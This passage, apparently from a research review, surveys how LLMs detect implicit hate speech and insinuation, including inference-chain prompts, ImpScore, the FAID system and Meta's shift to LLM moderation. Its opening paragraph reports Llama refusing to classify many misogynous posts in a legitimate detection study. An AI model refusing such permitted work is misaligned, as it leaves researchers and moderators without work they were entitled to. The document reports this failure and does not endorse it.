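Writing out the implied assumption helped Mistral considerably and made Llama worse. Llama's figures are hard to interpret because it usually gave a verdict without writing out the assumption, and its safety training made it refuse many of the English posts, which the researchers counted as misses. Counting refusals as correct would have raised Llama's score from 61.6% to 91.3%. Every comment was misogynous, so an LLM that flagged everything would score 100%, and the experiment can't show whether explanations cause false alarms.

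*Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs’ Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language* (2025) also includes harmless comments. Its material comes from the Chinese platforms Weibo and RedNote, and some of it takes several steps to understand. One man posted that his girlfriend was threatening to leave unless he spent a year's savings on a ring. A commenter replied that 400,000 would buy a fairly good freezer. The reader has to infer that the freezer is for hiding her body.

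Two linguists labelled the comments as harmless, hostile to women, hostile to men or opposed to discrimination, and the researchers kept the 3,097 on which both agreed. The linguists also wrote out their own reasoning for 400 of the hostile ones, in six steps based on relevance theory. When the researchers added these steps to a prompt one at a time, the first two made the LLMs less accurate, so they dropped them. The final prompt asks an LLM to:

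1. explain any metaphors and words with special meanings,
2. state the literal meaning of the comment,
3. identify anything in it that conflicts with gender equality, or answer "none",
4. decide whether the comment discriminates, and
5. choose a label.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the label directly | 64.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", with examples | 58.5% | 47.0% | 51.6% |
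| Inference chain | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.9% |

The chain raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points over the direct question. But 2,148 of the comments were harmless, so a program that labelled every comment harmless would be right 69.4% of the time, and only GPT-4o beat that. The low starting scores also show that the LLMs had mislabelled many harmless comments. DeepSeek made about 1,704 errors with the direct question, and only 949 comments were not harmless, so at least 755 of its errors were on harmless ones. Some of the chain's benefit may therefore have come from fewer false alarms rather than better detection of hidden hostility.

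The step-by-step prompt was a weak baseline because its worked examples were general-knowledge questions, such as where a shopper puts grapes before paying. The chain's third step also gives the LLM a standard to apply, which could improve its results even if it inferred the implied meaning no better. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) uses the theory more directly by putting summaries of Grice's account and relevance theory in the prompt.

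Later tests still found many omissions. *ToxiREX* (2026) had GPT-4o describe the toxic implications of social media comments in a fixed format. In 47 cases that the researchers examined, its description matched an annotator's 23 times, and it reported no implication 14 times. In many of the other ten, GPT-4o explained the implication correctly in free text but filled in the fields wrongly.

### Inferred from the text or supplied by the model

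The main objection to all these systems is that a fluent explanation may be a stereotype the model already associated with the group rather than an inference from the post. The Hamas tweet is an early example. Sap and colleagues' form may encourage this, because it has annotators write down stereotypes. A model trained on their answers can learn which claims usually accompany "Muslims" or "women" without learning to identify which one a particular post implies.

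GPT-3.5 had not been trained on this form, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also over-interpreted statements. In one case it wrote that a remark implied "people of color are not typically articulate", although neither the remark nor its setting concerned people of color.

A model can make this kind of mistake and still choose the correct label. One of the Chinese comments claimed that people belittle "mama's boys" because such men have strong mothers who are hard to take advantage of. The researchers took this as an insult to women who refuse to marry these men, implying that the women were after the family's money. An LLM using the inference chain wrote instead that the comment blamed strong mothers for harming their sons. It then chose the correct label, "hostile to women", so its answer is counted as correct in the accuracy table. A reviewer who relied on the explanation would have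 told the commenter that the comment insulted mothers.

Muti and colleagues conclude that the LLMs they tested relied mostly on common stereotypes about women instead of reasoning from the text. They checked 300 of the generated premises by hand and found about a third of the Italian ones and half of the English ones correct. In the English sample, 37% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong premise. This is good evidence that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, but the errors they print rarely show an LLM adding a stereotype and more often show it missing one. One comment compared a woman unfavorably with "Pozzi", who "didn't sing" but did the same job. The LLM wrote that Pozzi was the better singer, because it didn't recognize the name of the porn actress Moana Pozzi. Another comment called a woman an anorexic liar. The LLM found no misogyny because anorexia affects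 both sexes, although the Italian word for "anorexic" was in its feminine form.

At least one of the supposed errors looks correct. For "good girls don't get raped", the LLM wrote that women have control over whether they get raped. Muti and colleagues class this premise as a misreading because it supports the comment. But a warrant is supposed to support the claim, and the commenter seems to believe this one.

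Paci and colleagues' study of Italian political speeches is a broader test, since most of the implied statements aren't stereotypes about groups. Four LLMs had to choose the correct explanation of a passage from four options. The best, GPT-4o-mini, was right 70% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 91%. A simple rule that picked the option sharing the most wording with the passage scored 64%, higher than the other three LLMs.

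Without options to choose from, GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Linguists read 150 of its explanations for each type of prompt.

| Linguists' judgement | Direct question | Four examples | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally correct | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Correct among several explanations | 9% | 10% | 15% |
| Partially correct | 29% | 30% | 25% |
| Totally wrong | 39% | 38% | 33% |
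| No answer | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Only one linguist judged each explanation, and the standard was sometimes lenient. One speaker implied that the left-wing government had damaged Italy's image, but the linguist accepted an explanation that blamed politicians in general. The study shows that an LLM can write a reasonable-sounding explanation that misses the point, but it doesn't show that stereotypes were the cause.

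*Cracking the Code* (2025) offers evidence that explanations can produce false alarms. It gave LLMs information about how people encode hate. Giving them only the names of the techniques, or only examples, worked better than giving them combinations that included explanations. With more information, the LLMs were more likely to mistake neutral statements about sensitive groups for implicit hate.

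One reply to the objection is that human readers supply stereotypes too, as they do with the hiring sentence. But the text should give a reason to apply the stereotype, and researchers can test whether a model relies on such a reason by changing the text. If the writer adds that the women who apply already exceed the standards, a model that follows the text should no longer write that women are less qualified. Zhou and colleagues used paired settings for this kind of test, and GPT-3.5 largely failed it.

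GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini are old or small. Much stronger LLMs have appeared since, so the error rates above probably overstate how often a current model would fail. None of these studies measures how often the newest models supply a stereotype.

Other approaches change what the model writes. Wang and colleagues ask an LLM to explain who or what a post refers to without suggesting that the post is hateful or harmless, and a smaller classifier then judges the post and the explanation together. One of their examples is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which they say may allude to enslaved people thrown overboard. They say it could also refer to businesses dumping milk during the Great Depression, so even a neutral request can leave the target uncertain.

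When a post lacks context, the system has an LLM infer it. During training, the system revises the LLM's instructions until its verdict matches the human label or it reaches a limit on attempts. Another LLM agent checks the reasoning but doesn't have the real context either, so an invented context that leads to the right label could pass. The whole system was competitive on four datasets, although an older method that has LLMs debate possible signs of hate beat it on a few measures.

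*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses an LLM to write background information instead of an implied statement. For a tweet that said "trump" had sought visas for foreign workers, an older tool that looks up names described a trump card, while the LLM described Donald Trump's use of temporary work visas at his properties. A reviewer can check the LLM's description against news reports, which isn't possible with a claim about what the tweet's author meant.

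A classifier can also learn from implied statements without generating any when it judges a post. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses them in training to help classifiers handle datasets they haven't seen. This keeps a mistaken implied statement from influencing the verdict, but the reviewer has no statement to check.

Muti and colleagues recommend that a person verify each generated premise before a classifier uses it. The wording of the question that person is asked matters. Hoyle and colleagues asked whether a proposition was reasonable given the text, but a familiar stereotype can seem reasonable once it is written down. A stricter check would have reviewers write their own implied statement before they see the model's.

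## Large language models that judge posts against a written policy

After a model spells out a post's implied meaning, such as "women are less qualified", someone still has to compare that statement with the platform's rules to decide what should happen to the post. An LLM can also do this if the platform gives it the rule's text, the post and any available context, and asks for a verdict with reasons.

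### From a rule to a verdict

In this invented example, a platform asks an LLM about the hiring sentence.

| What the LLM receives | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Remove posts that state or imply that people are less able because of their sex. Leave up criticism of a particular hiring decision. |
| Post | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." |
| Context | The post replies to a news story about a fire department that is dropping its written exam to recruit women. |
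| Form of the answer | The implied statement, if any, then the part of the rule that applies, then "remove" or "leave up" |

"Leave up" would be a reasonable verdict, because the writer is criticizing one department's decision. Without the news story, "remove" would be easier to defend. Even with the story, the rule leaves the verdict unclear, because the same post can criticize a hiring decision and imply that women can't pass an exam. The LLM will pick a verdict anyway, and the people who wrote the rule may not learn which one until they read its output.

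Whether an LLM gives its reasons before or after its verdict can affect the verdict. An LLM generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. That influence can make the verdict better or worse.

The platform's software then acts on the verdict. Some systems also compute a score by comparing the probabilities that the LLM gave to "remove" and "leave up". The platform can apply thresholds to this score, as it would to a classifier's score.

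### What changes compared with retraining a classifier

A classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples, so a new rule makes some of the old labels wrong. Meta, for instance, announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about Antifa and the QAnon conspiracy movement when it also includes a threat signal. Before a classifier could apply this rule, reviewers would have to label a new set of posts and engineers would have to retrain the model. With an LLM, the platform can replace a paragraph of the model's instructions and test the new version on last week's posts the same day.

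The platform still needs labelled posts to check whether the LLM applies the rule correctly. Meta compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and says it deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than current methods. But reviewers can share a misreading, as six of seven did with the mocking "we will kill you" posts. If the reviewers in the comparison make the same mistake, an LLM that repeats it will be marked correct.

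The wording of the rule also matters more for an LLM than for a classifier trained on thousands of decisions. The classifier may pick up exceptions that reviewers apply but nobody has written down. An LLM has only the written rule and the general ideas about hate speech from its training, which may differ from the platform's. When the rule is vague, the LLM is likely to use those general ideas to decide what the rule leaves open.

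### Meta's move to LLMs

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules over the next few years. The announcement doesn't call these systems LLMs, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes them as built on LLMs. By June, AI did half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

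Meta reported that in early tests the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. None of these results concerns hate speech, veiled threats or insinuation.

Meta says the systems can adapt to code words, emoji meanings and the slang of small subcultures. Its example is a fake shop, which a system detected from the combination of a real sporting goods logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Readers of an insinuation also combine clues that might each look harmless. But whether a shop is fake doesn't depend on what its visitors think, while a moderator who reads "standards" as an insult to women is judging what other people will understand.

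The Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They based this warning on the Board's experience and gave no error rates. They also worried that LLMs would in effect decide what people may say, and urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

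The Oversight Board has since opened an inquiry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, it asks how LLMs compare with existing classifiers and reviewers, which posts should go to a person, how an LLM can use context without introducing bias or inventing facts, and how to audit these systems and handle appeals. In one of the comments the Board received, CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, said that posts need to be interpreted in context and that rules are enforced unevenly against accounts with large audiences.

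The Board will also draw on its own early access to Meta's LLM system. This access is confidential, so the public will learn only what the Board can report about the system's performance.

### What Meta's figures measure

In a direct comparison described in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the latest LLMs were better at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities than both Meta's existing automation and its human reviewers.

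Meta credits LLMs with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of what people saw in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). Nudity can usually be recognized without inferring unstated meaning, so the drop is little evidence of how well LLMs detect implied harm.

The same report gives precision as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta had earlier presented its error rate as less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because the second is a share of all content, including the vast number of posts that Meta never acted on. Neither figure separates LLMs from older filters or implied harm from explicit harm, and neither includes harmful posts that were missed in its count of errors.

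Meta estimates how much violating content it misses by having a sample labelled and calculating how common violations are. The estimate depends on who does the labelling. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Meta also announced that it would start using AI for these measurements. If that AI misses the same insinuations as the AI that enforces the rules, posts containing them will be neither removed nor counted in the estimate.

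### Early problems with false alarms, confidence and prompts

Researchers have tested LLMs on implied hate more directly, starting with models that are now old. In *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), Zhang, He and colleagues found that LLMs were so sensitive to certain groups and topics that they labelled harmless statements about them as hate speech. GPT-3.5 had shown the same tendency in tests for *COBRA Frames*.

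Zhang and colleagues also found that the LLMs' confidence scores stayed within a narrow range, however difficult the dataset was. When a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose an LLM reports about 90% confidence in every verdict, but is right 98% of the time on explicit insults and 60% of the time on insinuations. A platform that sends low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would send none of the insinuations, because they score about the same as the other posts.

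Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects, as they did for Mistral in tests by Muti and colleagues. Adding examples doesn't reliably fix this. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 five examples and ran the test three times on one Chinese dataset, its F1 averaged 72, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On an English dataset, the standard deviation was only 1.4.

More recent models are also sensitive to their instructions. Firoozfar and colleagues found this with GPT-5.4 when they tested it on coded posts. A platform therefore has to test the model and the written policy together.

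### How ImpScore measures implicitness

Most studies sort posts into explicit and implicit, but some implied meanings are much easier to recover than others. "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" can convey the same complaint as "You are talking too loudly", but the listener has to work it out. In *IMPSCORE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a model that gives any English sentence an implicitness score from 0 to 2. They define implicitness as the distance between a sentence's literal meaning and the meaning its author intends.

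ImpScore calculates the score in four steps:

1. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts the sentence into a list of 768 numbers.
2. ImpScore derives two shorter lists from it, each with 64 numbers. One is supposed to represent the literal meaning and the other the intended meaning.
3. It converts the second list so that the two are comparable.
4. It calculates 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

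Suppose each meaning is represented by a list of only two numbers, and the literal meaning is (1, 0). If the converted intended meaning is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the sentence scores 0.2, which is fairly explicit. If it is (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity is −0.6 and the score is 1.6.

ImpScore learns from 56,290 pairs, each with an implicit sentence and an explicit one that expresses roughly the same thing. It gets no labels for what a sentence literally means. The researchers took the pairs from 13 datasets and had GPT-3.5 write some of the explicit sentences. ImpScore incurs a penalty unless it scores the implicit sentence at least 0.5 higher than the explicit one. If they score 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the penalty is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A second penalty trains it to represent the intended meanings of paired sentences as more similar than those of unrelated sentences.

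ImpScore gave the implicit sentence the higher score in 95% of pairs that were not in its training data. Patterns specific to the datasets may partly explain this result. The implicit sentences averaged 110 characters and the explicit ones 67, so length alone would help tell them apart.

A small study with people is more reassuring. The researchers prepared sets of four sentences that expressed the same thing with increasing indirectness, and ten people ranked them from most explicit to most implicit. ImpScore's agreement with the intended order, measured by Kendall's tau (where 1 is a perfect match), was 0.73 on one group of five sets and 0.80 on the other. Individual participants ranged from 0.53 to 1.00. ImpScore always placed the most explicit and most implicit sentences correctly, and its only errors were in the order of the middle two.

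The researchers then used ImpScore to divide hateful posts from three datasets into eight bands of implicitness, and asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B whether each post was problematic. They also ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation service. All three systems detected fewer posts as implicitness rose, and very few in the highest bands of two datasets. In the third dataset, the two LLMs improved in the highest band, probably because the posts there were nearly identical.

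This is good evidence that an average score can hide failures on the least direct posts. But part of the decline may come from the labels, because annotators also agree less on posts that only hint at something. The test included no harmless posts, so a system could have detected more of the subtle ones by flagging more posts overall. The LLMs also weren't given a written policy, which might have helped them.

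ToxiGen's creators built the dataset to be implicit, but it scored low on ImpScore. Filters that did badly on ToxiGen may therefore do even worse on subtler material.

GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old and current LLMs are much more capable, so the published ImpScore results can't show whether the decline has disappeared, shrunk or moved to subtler posts. The 2026 tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coded posts can't show this either, because they group posts by type of code rather than by how indirect they are.

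### Sorting posts before judging them

A platform that used an LLM for every post would spend most of its computing time on easy ones. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang et al., August 2026) presents FAID, a system that sorts comments by the information needed to judge them, then uses a different method for each kind.

1. **Sorting.** A small BERT model receives definitions of three categories, the comment, and a sentence with a missing word. The researchers have linked a set of words to each category, and the comment goes to the category whose words BERT considers likeliest to fill the gap. They trained this step on only 15 labelled comments.
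2. **Surface wording is enough.** For a comment like "He only got the job because he is black", BERT fills another gap to decide whether the comment is hateful. FAID doesn't use an LLM here.
3. **Outside knowledge is needed.** For "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in", an LLM explains what the comment refers to, and a BERT classifier judges the comment and the explanation together.
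4. **Context is missing.** For "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", an LLM infers a likely setting and gives a verdict. It follows a playbook of numbered rules and has to cite the ones it uses.

The classifier in the third step starts with very few labelled examples, so it adds to them by giving provisional labels to the unlabelled test comments. It divides these comments into several parts and trains on one part after another, each time predicting the labels of the comments outside that part. A final classifier trains on the comments whose predictions never changed, then classifies all the test comments. The published accuracy was therefore measured on comments that the system had already processed in training, though without their true labels. Its accuracy could be lower on new posts.

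The playbook in the last step resembles a written policy, except that LLM agents revise it using ten labelled comments. A platform using this method would need to check that the revised rules still agreed with its published ones.

### How accurate and how fast FAID is

The researchers ran the LLM steps with GPT-4 in English and DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese. The table compares FAID's accuracy with that of three other methods. The first is AmpleHate, a BERT-based classifier that they trained on 400 to 800 labelled comments. The second is GPT-4 with five examples in its prompt. The third is DuPL, the older system in which LLMs debate possible signs of hate.

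| Dataset | AmpleHate | GPT-4 | DuPL | FAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (English) | 74.7% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (English) | 66.7% | 64.5% | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 73.6% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 89.2% | 82.9% | 80.4% | 91.3% |

FAID had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but some of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On State_ToxiCN, it led DuPL by 0.7 points, while its results had a standard deviation of 4.4. DuPL had a higher F1 than FAID on State_ToxiCN (80.8 against 73.0) and on the Implicit Hate Corpus (74.0 against 71.5). AmpleHate beat GPT-4 on three of the four datasets, so a small classifier with a few hundred labelled examples could compete with a general LLM of that generation.

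On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, FAID took an average of 1.84 seconds per comment, compared with 6.40 for DuPL and 0.03 to 0.05 for two small classifiers. On ProsCons, FAID took 3.57 seconds and DuPL took 5.33. Processing a million posts one after another would take 21 days at 1.84 seconds each, or a little over eight hours at 0.03 seconds. Platforms process many posts in parallel, so the difference mainly affects their costs.

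The researchers tested whether each method suited its category by trying the other two in its place. The table averages their accuracy figures over the four datasets.

| Type of comment | BERT alone | LLM explanation, then BERT | LLM with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface wording is enough | 78.6% | 69.4% | 80.0% |
| Outside knowledge is needed | 71.1% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Context is missing | 68.2% | 72.0% | 77.4% |

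An explanation helped most when the comment referred to something outside itself, and the playbook helped most when the setting was missing. For the easiest comments, the playbook was 4 to 7 points more accurate than BERT on three datasets and 13.5 points less accurate on ProsCons. FAID uses BERT for these comments, usually with some loss of accuracy, because BERT takes about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds while the playbook takes seconds or tens of seconds.

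FAID's sorting step put 81% to 94% of comments in the same category as human annotators did. Using the annotators' categories raised the final accuracy by at most 3.1 points. But replacing the sorting step with an ordinary BERT classifier, which was right about half the time, lowered the final accuracy on the Social Bias Inference Corpus from 82.3% to 51.9%.

Misdirected comments alone can't easily explain that drop, because even the worst pairing of method and category on that dataset was right 66% of the time. The middle method trains on the comments it receives, so sorting errors may also have harmed its training.

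Replacing GPT-4 with the newer Gemini 2.5 lowered accuracy on the Social Bias Inference Corpus from 82.3% to 72.9%, about the same as the accuracy with the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. A platform therefore can't assume that a newer LLM will improve a system tuned around another one.

FAID misjudged a comment that used a swear word to praise a gamer, which BERT flagged as hateful. FAID also missed the insinuation in a Chinese comment saying that a woman promoted so quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses".

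A third case is less clearly a mistake. FAID supplied a harmless context for "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" and let it through, while the dataset labelled it "hate". The sentence could be a vicious allusion to concentration camps if addressed to a member of a persecuted minority, but it is an ordinary pleasantry if addressed to a family booking a holiday. The text alone gives no reason to prefer the hateful reading, so a model that reliably reproduced the label would also flag the same message from a holiday company.

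### Judging a sentence and producing one

Platforms often want an LLM both to judge posts and to write explanations for users or reviewers. Sieker and Zarrieß tested whether ability in one role predicts ability in the other. Their April 2026 comparison covered 14 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it tested only three of them on false presuppositions.

That test was easier for the LLM judges than moderation would be, because a moderator has to notice a false presupposition without help. Each LLM received the presupposition in words, along with a question and an answer, and had to decide whether the answer accepted it. Even so, Mistral 7B chose the correct label out of three only a little over 30% of the time on one dataset. When it wrote its own answers, it rejected the false presupposition in just 2% of them.

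Another task used the difference between "the sun" and "a sun". "The" presupposes that there is only one, so a speaker who says "a sun" suggests that there might be others. The LLMs either chose between two words to complete a German sentence or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Many were better at judging, including Qwen-3-14B, whose accuracy was 56 points higher in that role. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate, respectively, at judging.

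A third task tested logical deduction instead of implied meaning. GPT-5 made no errors in completing conclusions or judging them, while GPT-4.1 scored 28 points higher at completing them than at judging them.

The two abilities don't always go together on the same item, either. On one set of false presuppositions, GPT-4o gave a good answer to 97% of the questions for which it had judged an answer correctly, and to 3% of the others. But when choosing between words, it did worse on the items it had judged correctly (64% right) than on those it had judged wrongly (100% right).

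A platform therefore has to test an LLM's verdicts and explanations separately, on the platform's own rules. Sieker and Zarrieß didn't test implicature or moderation, and they used one wording of the judging instructions for each task, so the exact gaps they found may not carry over to moderation.

Some of the failures came from formatting rather than misunderstanding. In the deduction task, the judges had to answer only "true" or "false", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so rarely that software could read just 5% of its judgements. The researchers counted the rest as wrong. A platform would have to decide whether to leave a post up when its software can't read the verdict.

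## When readers infer different meanings from the same sentence

Nearly every accuracy figure in the last three sections measures how often a model's label matches the one label counted as correct for each post. Researchers usually get that correct label by asking several people and keeping the most common answer, which discards how the others read the post. Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, kept every reader's answer and trained models to generate several interpretations of the same sentence.

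### What the readers recorded

The sentences come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In a first round, crowd workers read 6,820 sentences, marked the people each one mentioned, and said whether the author implied something about anyone's character. Two workers read each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers kept the 2,018 sentences in which a majority found an implied trait.

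At least five workers then read each of these sentences along with the title of the original post. They recorded three things:

1. their attitude towards the author, from very negative to very positive,
2. what the sentence meant to them, in their own words and including any hidden message, and
3. for each person mentioned, whether the author implied a character trait, which trait it was, and whether it was good or bad.

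They also placed each trait in a scheme based on Aristotle's ethics, in which a virtue lies between having too little of a quality and having too much. Ambition, for instance, could be lacking, proper or excessive. Two readers could therefore agree that an author was calling somebody ambitious but disagree about whether this was a criticism.

After removing careless answers, the researchers had 9,851 interpretations, or about 4.9 per sentence. Some interpretations of the same sentence differed widely. One author complained that the ANC, a South African party, had used its majority in parliament to pursue Marxist policies instead of building the country. One reader wrote, "Author is supporting apartheid." Another took the sentence to mean that the country had given importance to socio-economic policies. A moderator would probably look into the author's other posts after seeing only the first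 interpretation, but move on after seeing only the second.

Other interpretations went well beyond the wording. One author wrote that a judge should verify a woman's physical inability to give birth, and a reader summed this up as "Women should not have autonomy over their own bodies." In an automatic check, about a third of the interpretations didn't follow from the sentence alone. More of them followed when the check included the post's title, so many readers had probably used the title to interpret the sentence.

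### How much the readers disagreed

Every reader found a judgment of somebody's character in only 291 sentences, or 14.42%, even though the first round had already removed the sentences in which most workers saw no such judgment. This result is compatible with a typical reader noticing about two-thirds of the judgments, because unanimity is a demanding standard. If each of five readers independently had a 68% chance of noticing a judgment, all five would notice one in about 14.5% of sentences.

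When readers did find a trait, they often disagreed about whether it was good or bad. Allein and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.354, so the readers disagreed about 65% as often as they would have by chance. If they had called half of all traits good and half bad, two answers picked at random would differ 50% of the time, and two readers judging the same person would differ about 32% of the time.

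*ToxiREX* separates real differences between annotators from errors, from answers that are both correct, and from differences that follow from an earlier one. An alpha counts all of these the same way. For the hiring sentence, one annotator might write "women are less qualified" and another "hiring programs for women lower quality", and both could be right. An annotator who sees no insult will also leave the target blank, so a single difference in judgment produces two disagreements.

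### Two ways to generate several readings

Allein and colleagues trained two language models, GPT-2 and Google's T5, to write the interpretations. The input included the title, the sentence, and what a reader had recorded about the author and the people mentioned.

In the one-to-one set-up, the model receives one reader's attitude and judgments, writes that reader's interpretation, and then starts again with the next reader. In the one-to-many set-up, it receives all the readers' attitudes and judgments and writes all the interpretations in a single response, so each can depend on the ones before it.

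A model that writes five interpretations in a row may write the same thing five times. To discourage this, the researchers first put the human interpretations in order, from the closest in meaning to the original sentence to the most distant, and trained the model on them in that order. They also tried adding a penalty to the training:

penalty = max(0, sim(*i*ⱼ, *s*) − sim(*i*ⱼ₋₁, *s*) + 0.05)

Here sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, *s* is the sentence, and *i*ⱼ is the interpretation that the model has just written. If the previous interpretation had a similarity of 0.80 to the sentence and the next one has 0.78, the penalty is 0.78 − 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.03. If the next one has 0.70 instead, there is no penalty. The model learns to move further from the literal wording with each interpretation, which also keeps the interpretations different from one another.

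The penalty lowered the ROUGE-L score of T5's one-to-many interpretations against the human ones from 31–33 to 23–25, and most other measures fell too. The researchers therefore used the version of T5 trained on ordered interpretations without the penalty for their remaining tests.

T5's output was often tame. One writer had heard a lot about adults changing jobs "just to get bigger wages, and honestly?" Human interpretations ranged from "Adults are changing jobs for bigger paychecks" to "Capital pursuit is not worth moral sacrifice." T5 produced a close paraphrase, a near copy, a question about whether adults now change jobs to earn more, and "Adults are getting richer," which misses the point.

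Two graduates in English linguistics checked T5's interpretations of 100 sentences. They rated most as related to the original sentence but different in meaning. About 18% were paraphrases, and 7% to 13% were exact copies. The variety in T5's interpretations of a sentence was also a poor guide to the variety in human ones, with a weak correlation of 0.16 that could easily be chance.

The models produced these results after receiving each reader's attitude and judgments. If a reader had recorded that the author was calling someone greedy, the model received the word "greedy". A platform has no such record for a new post, so it would have to predict how each reader would judge the people in the post before it could generate that reader's interpretation. Allein and colleagues did not test that step.

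### What the moderation test found

The researchers then asked whether interpretations could expose harm that a filter misses in the original sentence. They scored every sentence and interpretation with Perspective, and the scores are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures below for human interpretations come from the training sentences, while those for generated interpretations come from sentences the model had not seen.

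| | Human readings | Generated readings |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reading scored as more toxic than the sentence | 88.63% | 81.86% |
| The same, if the scores were interchangeable | about 83% | about 78% |
| At least one reading scored 20 or more points higher | 14.66% | 4.90% |

Chance alone would produce most of the headline result in the first row. Each sentence has an average of 4.9 interpretations, which makes 5.9 texts in total. If each text were equally likely to get the highest score, the original sentence would score highest 17% of the time and one of the interpretations would do so the other 83%. Five faithful paraphrases that differed only in a few harmless words would produce about the same 83%.

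The human readings are nearly 6 points above that baseline. With some 1,600 training sentences, this gap is unlikely to be luck, so people's interpretations do tend to be slightly more toxic than the sentences. But the effect is much smaller than a reader might guess from the 88.63% figure. T5 seems to have written about 3.6 interpretations per sentence, which puts its baseline at 78%. The percentages fit a test set of 204 sentences, which is small enough that T5's lead of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

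The 20-point test is more informative because trivial differences in wording seldom move a score that far. By this test, about one sentence in seven had a human interpretation substantially more toxic than the sentence itself. T5 produced such an interpretation for about one in twenty.

T5's readings and human readings mostly flagged different sentences for toxicity. Of the test sentences that human readings flagged by the 20-point test, T5's readings recovered 4.76%, which is what 1 out of 21 would give. T5 flagged 10 of the 204 sentences, or 4.90%. Picking 10 sentences at random would recover 4.90% of the human cases on average, so T5 did no better than chance. It did better on attacks on a person's identity, where it recovered a third of the human cases while flagging 3.43% of the sentences, but that amounts to at most seven flags.

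In one example from Allein and colleagues, T5 turned the sentence "But the Democrats?" into "The author wonders if the Democrats are incompetent", which raised the insult score from 1 to 37. The three human readers took the sentence as a simple question about the party. T5 had learned that people on this forum often imply that somebody is incompetent, and it added the accusation itself. Allein and colleagues suggest that their small number of human readers may have missed some offensive meanings that T5 found, but their examples make this hard to believe.

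A third test was for the posts that matter most to a moderator, where the sentence scores below 10 for toxicity but an interpretation scores above 50. Of the 812 training sentences that scored below 10, about 0.3%, or two or three sentences, had such a human interpretation. Change My View is moderated, so it may contain few veiled insults. Perspective may also have missed some, since even an interpretation as harsh as "Women should not have autonomy over their own bodies" contains no rude words.

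### Which readers see harm

A platform might hope to predict which readers will find a post harmful. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swear words. Some of these were openly contemptuous, while others only implied their contempt, as in "Where is white history month?"

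The table shows how strongly people's beliefs correlated with how racist they found these five posts. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.

| Characteristic of the annotator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech harms the people it targets | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
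| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

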